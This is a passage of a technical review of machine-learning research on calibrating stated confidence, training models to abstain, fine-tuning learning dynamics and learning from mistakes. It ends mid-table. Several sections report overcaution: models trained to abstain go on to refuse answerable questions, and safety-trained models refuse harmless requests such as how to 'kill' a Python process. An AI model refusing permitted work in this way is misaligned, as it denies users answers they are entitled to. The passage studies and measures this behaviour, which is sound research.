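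Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Their reward is $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. Training lowered calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

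The model did more than lower its confidence uniformly. If it had stated 35.8% confidence for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.23. Its actual score was 0.166, which is possible only if its confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues then compared the model before and after training. Training had changed its token probabilities mainly at the digits of the stated confidence and very little in the reasoning. Even at those digits, the overall pattern of internal activations was almost the same as before in every layer. They also used a "logit lens", which shows what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. Before training, right and wrong answers both led to high confidence digits. After training, the late layers gave low digits to many of the wrong answers. They conclude that training sharpened a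 weak signal that was already there.

The small size of the internal changes fits this conclusion, but it doesn't show how well the original signal predicted errors, and a small change could also add new information. In their second method, they trained a model to write a special marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact, and this changed the late layers much more. So some ways of expressing doubt seem to require more than exposing an existing signal.

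If training mostly affects the digits a model writes to state its confidence, other signs of confidence may not change, such as the token probabilities of its answers. The model would then look more cautious to a user who reads the stated number, but software that relies on those probabilities might detect almost no difference.

Simpler methods did not do as well as the confidence reward. Temperature scaling lowered calibration error from 0.357 to 0.185 across five sets of factual questions, but the model still gave 69.4% of its wrong answers with confidence above 50%. Supervised fine-tuning on confidence labels cut that share to between 7% and 9%, but reduced accuracy from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4%. The confidence reward cut the share to 3.2% and calibration error to 0.036, and raised accuracy to 27.4%.

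### Training models to abstain

Abstention fine-tuning comes closest to ordinary correction, because it starts from the same list of missed questions. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version called R-Tuning. Developers ask the model a set of questions, then fine-tune it to give the right answer to those it got right and to say "I don't know" to those it got wrong.

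Reinforcement learning can reward abstention too. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, confirmed that rewarding only right answers makes models less willing to abstain. Training on mathematics problems cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. They then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, most of which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. They rewarded the model on these only for answering "I don't know".

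| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The first figure in each pair comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second from training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The smallest model changed little at 10%, but it refused to answer about 90% of unanswerable questions after training with 30%.

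The transfer from mathematics to facts is striking because the factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, are so unlike mathematics. But the results may depend on an instruction Shi and colleagues added to every question, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. All 1,032 factual test questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the researchers did not test whether their models now refused ordinary factual questions. On answerable mathematics, accuracy mostly fell by five points or less, but on one small set of competition problems it fell by three to ten points, depending on the model.

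In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured both kinds of refusal. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. For unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. For answerable questions, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

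| | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 with no penalty for wrong refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

The original model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals were misleading as warnings. After training, it refused unanswerable questions more than three times as often as answerable ones.

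The improvement was much smaller on two benchmarks that were not part of training, where refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. Liang and colleagues also tried prompting the original model without training it. Including five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised its refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. This is further evidence that the model could already recognise many unanswerable questions, and that training mainly changed how it responded to them.

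### Abstaining too much

Training that rewards abstention can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. Abstain-R1 refused about 20 more of every 100 answerable questions than the version trained without unanswerable questions, and got about 10 fewer right. If the two models are otherwise similar, about half of those extra refusals replaced a right answer. The penalty for wrong refusals reduces these refusals. Without it, the model refused more than a third of the answerable questions.

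R-Tuning has a similar drawback. An and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on trivia, then tested the model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They gave one score out of 100 for answering questions that the original model had got right, and another for abstaining on those it had got wrong. Prompting the model to abstain if unsure gave scores of 61.4 for answering and 56.3 for abstaining. R-Tuning raised the abstention score to 78.1 but lowered the answering score to 47.0. Caution spread to questions outside the training data, including many the model could answer.

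An and colleagues attribute part of the problem to labels based on a single answer. The model may guess correctly by luck, or get something wrong that it usually knows. Training can then teach it to answer one question and say "I don't know" to another when it is equally unsure about both. The model can't learn a consistent rule from such pairs, so it abstains too often or keeps guessing.

Their remedy, GeoDe, fits a probe to the model's internal activations to separate questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong. If $x$ is the activation vector for a question, $w$ the probe's weights and $b$ a constant, the distance from the dividing line is

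$$d=\frac{|w^{\top}x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

GeoDe keeps only the quarter of the questions farthest from the line, where the probe's predictions are most certain, and fine-tunes the model on those. On Natural Questions, this raised the answering score from 47.0 to 54.0 while the abstention score stayed at about 78. Cleaner labels therefore reduced the excess caution, but the model still answered fewer of the questions it could get right than with the simple prompt.

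### Abstention that depends on the prompt

Models may also abstain because of how a question is presented. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems with a definite true-or-false answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and in one response the model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty."

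Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these questions and had abstained partly by imitating how doubtful answers look.

The score of 66% is less damaging than it sounds, because guessing alone would get 50% of true-or-false questions right. A model would score about 66% if it knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed the rest. The models' accuracy on the full set was about 79%, so the questions they had abstained on were harder than average. They also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the right answer. The extra option seems to have made the models more willing to abstain, but they still didn't abstain at random.

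The effect nearly disappeared on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. Ling and colleagues compared Gemma models and found that instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model to follow requests, made the smaller models abstain more but made little difference in the larger ones.

Still, the finding makes it harder to interpret studies that measure caution only by counting abstentions. Shi and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an answer in every prompt, and Moon's experiments showed how much offering that option can raise abstention. A better test of general caution would leave out the option, or measure how much more often the model abstains on questions it would get wrong than on questions it would get right.

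### Calibration without discrimination

A model can also improve its calibration without getting better at recognising its errors. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few high confidence values to match its average accuracy.

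Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's habits before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model actually states. If the model states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all the values it states. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right and the model always states either 0.9 or 0.5. If it uses the two equally often, the signal towards 0.5 is 0.04. If it states 0.5 only 1% of the time, the signal is about 0.0016, or 25 times weaker. The better value is so rare that the model hardly learns to use it.

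After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR did raise AUROC in the original experiments, which started from a base model. That may have left more room for different confidence values, although the base model's initial discrimination was poor.

Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues add a supervised stage called CalibSFT to widen the range of confidence values the model gives. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of correct responses and its own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its correct responses have a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. The model learns reasoning only from correct responses but learns confidence from all of them, so it learns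 low confidence from its errors without learning to repeat them. This stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

Poor discrimination becomes a practical problem when a user can tolerate few errors. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured what share of its answers a model could give, starting with the most confident, while keeping the error rate at or below 5%. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for 60 answers and 5 are wrong. The error rate is 8.3%, which is over the limit, and because all 60 have the same confidence, the user has to accept all of them or none. In their mathematics tests, a model trained with RLCR could give only 0.8% of its answers within the limit.

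Their alternative, CARE, rewards each confidence by comparison with other answers. It pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the threshold $\tau$ that keeps the error rate within the limit. A right answer earns a reward for being above the threshold and a penalty for being below it, and a wrong answer the reverse:

$$R=(2z-1)\,\operatorname{sign}(q-\tau)\,|q-\tau|^{k}$$

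With $\tau=0.5$ and $k=2$, an answer given with 0.7 confidence earns 0.04 if it is right and loses 0.04 if it is wrong. CARE uses several error limits at once and adds a reward for varied confidence values. It raised the usable share of mathematics answers from 0.8% to 42.4%, with the same accuracy as RLCR. After training on HotpotQA, the usable share on other subjects rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

Discrimination can improve on new subjects when the training rewards it, but the gain may be narrow. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained on mathematics and tested on general knowledge and reasoning, the usable share rose from 4.9% to 15.9%. But the average error across all levels of coverage fell only from 38.7% to 37.7%, and accuracy was three points lower than with RLCR.

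### How the target differs from a correction

An ordinary correction trains the model on an answer, such as "Canberra", which contains no information about how sure the model should be of its other answers, so any general change in confidence is a side effect. The methods in this section add that information to the training target or the reward, as a number, a hedge, an "I don't know" or a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their success shows that developers can teach general caution, but not that a model learns it from having its errors corrected. Liang and colleagues' model refused almost nothing after training without unanswerable questions, which suggests that correcting errors may not teach general caution.

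Developers can correct a model's errors and teach it general caution at the same time. RLCR raised accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 22 points while also improving calibration. But with a fixed list of errors, the two aims need different questions. Once the model has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra, a 35% confidence label no longer fits that answer. The label may still fit similar questions that nobody has corrected, so developers would have to use it on those.

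## How one training step moves confidence on other questions

The four views make different assumptions about how correcting one answer affects a model's answers to other questions. On the patch view, it barely affects them. The view that training on right answers makes a model surer of everything assumes that training a model towards one answer also affects its answers to many other questions. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a formula for the size of this effect.

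### The three terms of the formula

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a question $x_u$ with target answer $y_u$, and researchers observe another question, $x_o$. If answers are one token long, the change on the observed question is approximately

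$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

The last term, $G$, is the error signal on the trained question. In ordinary fine-tuning, it is the model's probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. If the model gives Sydney 0.70 and Canberra 0.20, their entries in $G$ are 0.70 and −0.80. The minus sign at the front flips their signs, so Sydney's logit falls and Canberra's rises. Once the model gives Canberra 0.99, every entry is close to zero and the step changes very little.

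$K$ measures how similar the two questions are to the model. It is the product of their gradients, which describe how the model's logits on each question would respond to a small change in each weight. If the same weights affect both questions in the same way, $K$ is large, and a training step on one question also changes the logits on the other. $K$ plays the same role as the overlap between keys in ROME's formula, but it covers all the weights that training can change.

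The matrix $A = I-\mathbf{1}\pi^{\top}$ depends on $\pi$, the model's current probabilities for the observed question. It subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from each answer's logit change. This keeps the probabilities summing to 1, so an answer can become more probable just because the other answers' logits fall. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a thesis that extends the analysis to GRPO, treats $G$ as a force whose effect depends on $K$ and $A$.

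Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated the formula on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changed it for images that look different.

The formula is accurate only for small steps. To follow training over many steps, Ren and Sutherland also assume that one question's relative influence on the others stays fairly stable, which they checked for both digits and language models. For longer answers, the effects of the tokens add up, and $K$ depends on the answer so far as well as on the question. Two unrelated questions may therefore become more similar once their answers begin the same way.

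### Three steps on a single question

The simplest case is a step's effect on the question it trains on. Suppose there are only three possible replies, the step size is 1, and $K$ leaves each push unchanged. Real steps are much smaller, but a large one makes the pattern easier to see. The table gives the exact softmax probabilities after one step.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | "I don't know" |
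|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After rewarding the right answer | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After penalising the wrong answer | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Rewarding the right answer raises its logit by 0.80 and lowers the logits of the wrong answer by 0.70 and "I don't know" by 0.10. The probability of "I don't know" stays about the same because the wrong answer's logit falls much more. After a second step of the same kind, the probabilities are 0.22 for the wrong answer, 0.70 for the right answer and 0.08 for "I don't know", so further training does reduce the probability of "I don't know".

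Penalising the wrong answer reverses the sign of the error signal for that answer. Its logit falls by 0.30, while the logits of the two alternatives, one of which is "I don't know", rise by 0.20 and 0.10. The wrong answer becomes less probable but is still the most probable of the three.

The result is very different when the penalised answer is already unlikely. Suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training penalises the third. The logits change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities become about 0.96, 0.04 and 0.002. The third answer's probability could fall by at most 0.01, so most of the first answer's gain comes from the second, even though training did not penalise it.

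Ren and Sutherland show that, for one-token answers, penalising an answer always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most probable remaining answer. They call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the model already gives its top answer a high probability and when the penalised answer is very unlikely. If a developer kept penalising "Sydney" as the capital of Australia after the model had switched to another answer, the model would become more confident in the new answer, whether that was "Canberra" or another error such as "Melbourne".

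The researchers tested this with DPO, which penalises the rejected response in each pair. The models had 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, and the 5,000 response pairs came from existing datasets, so the models themselves might never have produced those responses. During DPO, nearly every response they tracked became less probable, including the preferred ones and reworded versions of them. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers looked at the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred response. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the trained responses from −130 to −90.

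If squeezing comes from penalising unlikely answers, making those answers more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, and the probability of other responses then fell more slowly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, instead trained a model that handles images and text, multiplying each penalty by a weight that approaches zero as the rejected answer becomes unlikely. They report better calibration than with ordinary DPO.

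### Why hedges might carry further than answers

The formula also suggests which effects of a correction are likely to reach other questions. Suppose that, when asked for Canada's capital, the model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.85, "I don't know" 0.10 and other answers 0.05. Suppose too that 0.3 of every push on the question about Australia carries over to this one.

Rewarding "Canberra" once raises its logit on the Canadian question by 0.24. If its probability there was 0.0001, it rises to about 0.00013, which makes no practical difference. A change to the logit of "Sydney" matters just as little there. But "I don't know" is a plausible reply to both questions, so changing its logit noticeably affects both.

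| Step on the Australian question | Change in the "I don't know" logit on the Canadian question | Probability of "I don't know" there |
|---|---|---|
| Reward "Canberra" | −0.03 | 0.097 |
| Penalise "Sydney" | +0.03 | 0.103 |
| Reward "I don't know" | +0.27 | 0.127 |

Right answers differ from question to question, but "I don't know", "possibly" and "I'm not sure" fit almost any question. If a correction changes how likely the model is to use these phrases, it could therefore affect many questions unrelated to the corrected fact. The effect could also add up over a set of corrections, because training on each right answer makes "I don't know" less likely. Each correction has a weak effect, which shrinks as "I don't know" becomes less probable. Training that rewards abstention has a much stronger effect on "I don't know", nine times as strong in this example.

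This is an inference from the formula, and Ren and Sutherland did not test it. It also assumes, as the example does, that a push on one token acts on the same token in the other question.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives some support for that assumption. It splits $K$ into two parts. The first is the inner product of the two questions' features, which are the vectors the model computes just before its logits. This part multiplies every push by the same number, as in the example. The second part comes from changes to the features themselves, and it can turn a push on one token into a push on others.

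The features of different texts were quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so none were negative. Under these conditions, the first part of the update always raises the rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the other question is about.

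Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident. A model samples its own answers, mostly ones it already gives high probability, and rewarding them raises that probability further. In a test with GRPO on a model with 2.8 billion weights, the entropy of the reply's first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell steadily. After one epoch it was 1.5 for high-reward data and 2.4 for low-reward data. Tomihari concludes that most of the increase in confidence came from the high-reward examples and that confidence did not rise equally on everything. However, the two groups may have differed before training.

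### Measurements on untrained replies

The closest test of whether training a model to use certain wording on some questions makes that wording more likely on others comes from safety training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful replies and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. They tracked the total probability that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model gave to a set of refusals. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, that probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, even though about 95% of the training examples had helpful replies.

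That figure comes from a single ordinary request. The evidence is broader for harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The trained models refused more than 20% of these. Lu and colleagues measured $K$ between these requests and harmful ones for the first token of the reply, using 25 prompts of each kind, and found that it stayed high. They then added a training stage before safety training that made the model represent the two kinds of request differently. Safety training then produced fewer mistaken refusals, as the formula predicts.

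These results support the idea that a reply learned for some questions can spread to others, most of all to questions the model treats as similar. But safety refusals are different from admissions of ignorance, and these models were trained directly on refusals. A set of corrections contains no refusals, so it could affect refusals only through the much weaker indirect effects in the table.

Other measurements by Ren and Sutherland complicate the contrast between answers and hedges. They tracked how probable various responses to a given question were during ordinary fine-tuning. Responses to other training questions became steadily more probable. The probability of similar responses that were not in the training set rose slightly at first and then fell, while that of random strings of words fell throughout. So whole answers can carry over from one question to another, which Ren and Sutherland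 suggest is one reason fine-tuned models make things up. These were long replies to open-ended requests, and they probably share more wording than one-word answers such as "Canberra" and "Ottawa".

Shen and colleagues found that models stopped giving answers like "I don't know" after training on new facts, which also fits the inference. Anand found that a thousand edits hardly changed estimated average confidence, but this is at most weak evidence against it, because ordinary multiple-choice questions don't offer "I don't know" as an answer. A better test would be to train a model on true corrections and, after each step, measure the probability of the same few hedges on unrelated questions.

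### Shared machinery for confidence

A correction could also affect other questions by changing parts of the model that control confidence in general. Researchers have found several candidates for these parts by changing activations in models that are already trained. These experiments can show what a part does, but not whether corrections would alter it.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which come close to being a general control for token probability. These neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, but they write almost entirely in directions that the final weight matrix maps to nearly zero. Their output makes the model's internal vector longer, so a normalisation step scales the whole vector down, which brings all the logits closer together. This makes the model less confident without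 changing which answer is most likely. For example, if the differences between logits shrink by a fifth, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.13.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing each neuron's activation at its average, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding its scale constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion weights. When a passage repeated, these neurons lowered the model's confidence in its next-word prediction, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

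If training changed the output weights of such neurons, confidence could shift on every subject while the answers stayed the same, and the usual locality tests would not detect the shift. The neurons are more active in some contexts than in others, so the shift could be uneven, and discrimination could change too.

Models may have a separate mechanism for declining to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of features, to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film or other subject. Pushing activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent facts about subjects it didn't know. They had trained the autoencoder on the base model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version, so they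 suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) similarly found that an internal direction separating true statements from false ones persists after post-training.

If a model has such a control, corrections could plausibly reduce abstention in general. Training the model to answer questions about subjects it doesn't recognise could weaken the link between not recognising a subject and refusing to answer, across all subjects. The steering experiments show that this link exists, but not that training on right answers weakens it.

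*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a feature tied to the wording of refusals. It was active in all 147 refusals examined but also in 49% of 402 wrong answers, so it is a poor detector of ignorance. It mainly affects the word that opens a refusal, such as "As". The experimenters tested only this feature of the refusal direction by intervention, and the evidence for the others is correlational. They found no feature that marked invented answers. If one opening word largely determines whether a small model refuses, training pressure on that word could spread to other questions because refusals share it.

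Stated confidence seems to depend on a different part of the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two 3-billion-weight chat models questions and then how confident they were in their answers, from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one in the model's own turn and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They used the cases where this sharply lowered confidence to trace the connections responsible for the high numbers.

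The top ten components overlapped by at least 80% across three sets of questions and were mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference for high numbers by 74% to 79% on the two sets tested. Shifting the activations of the top ten components lowered calibration error on one set from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama.

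At that setting, Llama's Brier score was 0.161. A model that stated 20% confidence for every answer and got 20% right would score 0.16, so much of the improvement may have come from lower confidence overall rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones. Either way, a small internal change moved stated confidence across a whole set of questions.

The components responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was right, so replacing a wrong answer with a right one may leave stated confidence almost as high as before. Fine-tuning that happened to alter these layers could change stated confidence on many subjects. Zhao and colleagues did not train any weights, and they leave open whether post-training strengthens these connections.

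Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, give less clear evidence. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to multiple-choice questions by correctness and confidence, then identified the heads that supported each group. Switching off six to eight heads that supported confident errors but not confident right answers gave Llama 3.1 a calibration error of 0.049 and 61% accuracy on MMLU. This was only slightly better than temperature scaling, a single general adjustment to confidence, which gave 0.057 and 60%.

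Switching off only the heads that supported confident errors cut accuracy to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and raised calibration error to 0.47. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did about as much damage, cutting accuracy to 21%. The first result is therefore weak evidence that these heads cause overconfidence, and it suggests many of the heads involved in confident errors also help the model answer correctly.

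## Whether the mistake is replaced, explained or penalised

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, a developer can correct it in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces the mistake with "Canberra", and the wrong answer never appears in the training data. A training example can instead include the wrong answer, explain why it is wrong and correct it. Training can also penalise "Sydney" directly, making it less probable. These methods may affect confidence differently, but most researchers who compare them report only accuracy.

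### Mistakes shown with a repair

In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong solutions from several models and asked GPT-4 to name the wrong step, explain it and finish the solution correctly. In one example, a man spends $2,000 making a film and sells 50,000 copies at a profit of $9 each. The wrong solution gives a total profit of $450,000, and the correction identifies the omitted $2,000 cost. The question and the wrong solution are the training input and the correction is the target, so the model learns to write corrections rather than errors.

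This method, called LEMA, added about 12,500 corrections to about 32,000 ordinary worked solutions for school mathematics. The largest Llama 2 model reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 81.4% when trained on the ordinary solutions alone. When An and colleagues gave both versions the same amount of training text, the difference was 1.4 points. They reported each model's best checkpoint, so a difference that small could be noise in a single comparison. However, corrections raised accuracy for all five models on all five tasks. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (2024) reports gains from a related method, mistake tuning, which marks wrong reasoning during training.

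In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct themselves in the middle of an answer. Each training example has a solution up to its first wrong step, then a remark that identifies the error, then a correct solution that either repairs the step or starts again with a different approach. Some of the errors came from Llama 3, and GPT-4o deliberately made others of the kinds Llama 3 tends to make.

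After training on 88,900 such examples, Llama 3 averaged 62.4% on seven sets of mathematics problems, compared with 58.3% after training on about as many correct solutions by GPT-4o. It also became better at fixing wrong solutions shown to it, at 84.7% compared with 80.0%. The wrong part of each example had to be short. When Pan and colleagues continued it past the first error, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 38.3% to 22.8%, possibly because the model was learning to imitate bad reasoning.

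Both groups judged their models by accuracy, so the effect on confidence is an open question. A remark such as "that step is wrong" fits almost any question, as "I don't know" does, so training on it could make a model express doubt more often in general. But Pan and colleagues discarded every example that ended in a wrong answer, so every doubt in their data leads to a right answer rather than an abstention. A model trained this way might express more doubt while reasoning but still answer just as definitely, a pattern that Kirichenko and colleagues saw in reasoning models.

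### Training on wrong answers

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, fine-tuned models on complete, uncorrected solutions with wrong final answers, as if these were good examples. A 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics problems scored 53.5% on mathematics whether it had imitated right or wrong solutions. On tests of general reasoning, it scored 66.2% after imitating wrong solutions and 51.4% after imitating right ones.

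Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the wrong solutions, many of which contain sound steps. Some of the solutions may not have been wrong. An AI model sorted the errors in the mathematics data by type and put about 70% under "evaluation system", which might mean that an automatic check had rejected acceptable answers.

They also report that training on wrong solutions raised entropy, the spread of the model's token probabilities, by 36%. The formula for entropy is

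$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Three options with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.80, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.15. Tian and colleagues' evidence for a benefit concerns accuracy rather than calibration, although higher entropy often looks like caution.

Wrong answers may also teach a distinction that right answers alone do not. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the right answers to 6,615 school science questions. On new questions, right answers became more probable, but the probability of plausible wrong ones hardly fell. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. They then trained a second copy on wrong answers and scored each option $a$ for a question $q$ by the difference between the two:

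$$\log p_{\text{right}}(a\mid q)-\log p_{\text{wrong}}(a\mid q)$$

Accuracy rose to 81%. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added almost 15 points, which suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. Plausible errors, such as giving "salt water" as an example of a compound, helped most.

But even wrong answers taken from an unrelated test raised accuracy to 70%, so part of the gain may come from the subtraction itself, which cancels out how probable an answer's wording is regardless of the question. The method also needs two copies of the model and a list of options to choose from. The results show that errors contain useful information about which answers are wrong, but not that penalising errors would improve a single model's confidence.

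### Rewards alone and penalties alone

Reinforcement learning on checked answers normally rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones in the same step. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each, and either rewarded only the right attempts or penalised only the wrong ones. The table shows how often the model solved new problems in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts was right.

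| Training | One attempt | Best of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Penalties alone raised accuracy about as much as rewards did, without showing the model any right answers. Entropy on the new problems fell quickly with rewards only, stayed near its original level with penalties only, and ended up in between with both.

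Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found an even larger contrast when they trained the same model on about 17,000 problems. Final entropy was 0.884 with penalties only, about sixty times the 0.015 with rewards only. Despite this difference in entropy, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was almost the same, at 42.7% with penalties only and 42.3% with rewards only.

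Training with penalties alone can make a model worse. Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) and saw the same pattern in entropy. But for a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one, both rewards alone and penalties alone reduced accuracy. Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess answers without reasoning when trained only with rewards. With only penalties, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because each penalty moved probability from likely tokens to others, including irrelevant ones. Tang and colleagues also varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best accuracy when penalties counted twice as much as rewards.

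The contrast in entropy is surprising because the two kinds of training have the same goal. In Zhu and colleagues' equations, rewards maximise the total probability of right answers and penalties minimise the total probability of wrong ones. These always add up to 1:

$$\sum_{\text{wrong}}\pi(y\mid x)=1-\sum_{\text{right}}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Rewards and penalties would change the weights in the same way if training could count every possible answer at every step. Their effects presumably differ because each step uses only a few sampled answers. A reward makes the sampled correct solutions more probable and every other solution less probable, including other correct ones. A penalty makes the sampled wrong solutions less probable, which raises the probability of all the others.

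### Which penalties flatten the distribution

A penalty can raise or lower entropy, depending on how probable the penalised token was. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derived an approximate formula for the change. Apart from a limit on the size of updates and a weighting term, the contribution of a token with probability $\pi$ is proportional to

$$-A\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi+H)$$

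Here $A$ is positive for a reward and negative for a penalty. The last bracket is positive when $\pi$ is above $e^{-H}$, so $e^{-H}$ is the threshold between likely and rare tokens. In the example with an entropy of 0.80, the threshold is 0.45.

This gives four cases. Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. Penalising a likely token raises entropy, and penalising a rare one lowers it. The training steps worked through for the squeezing effect fall into the same four cases, and their exact probabilities give these entropies:

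| Training step | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
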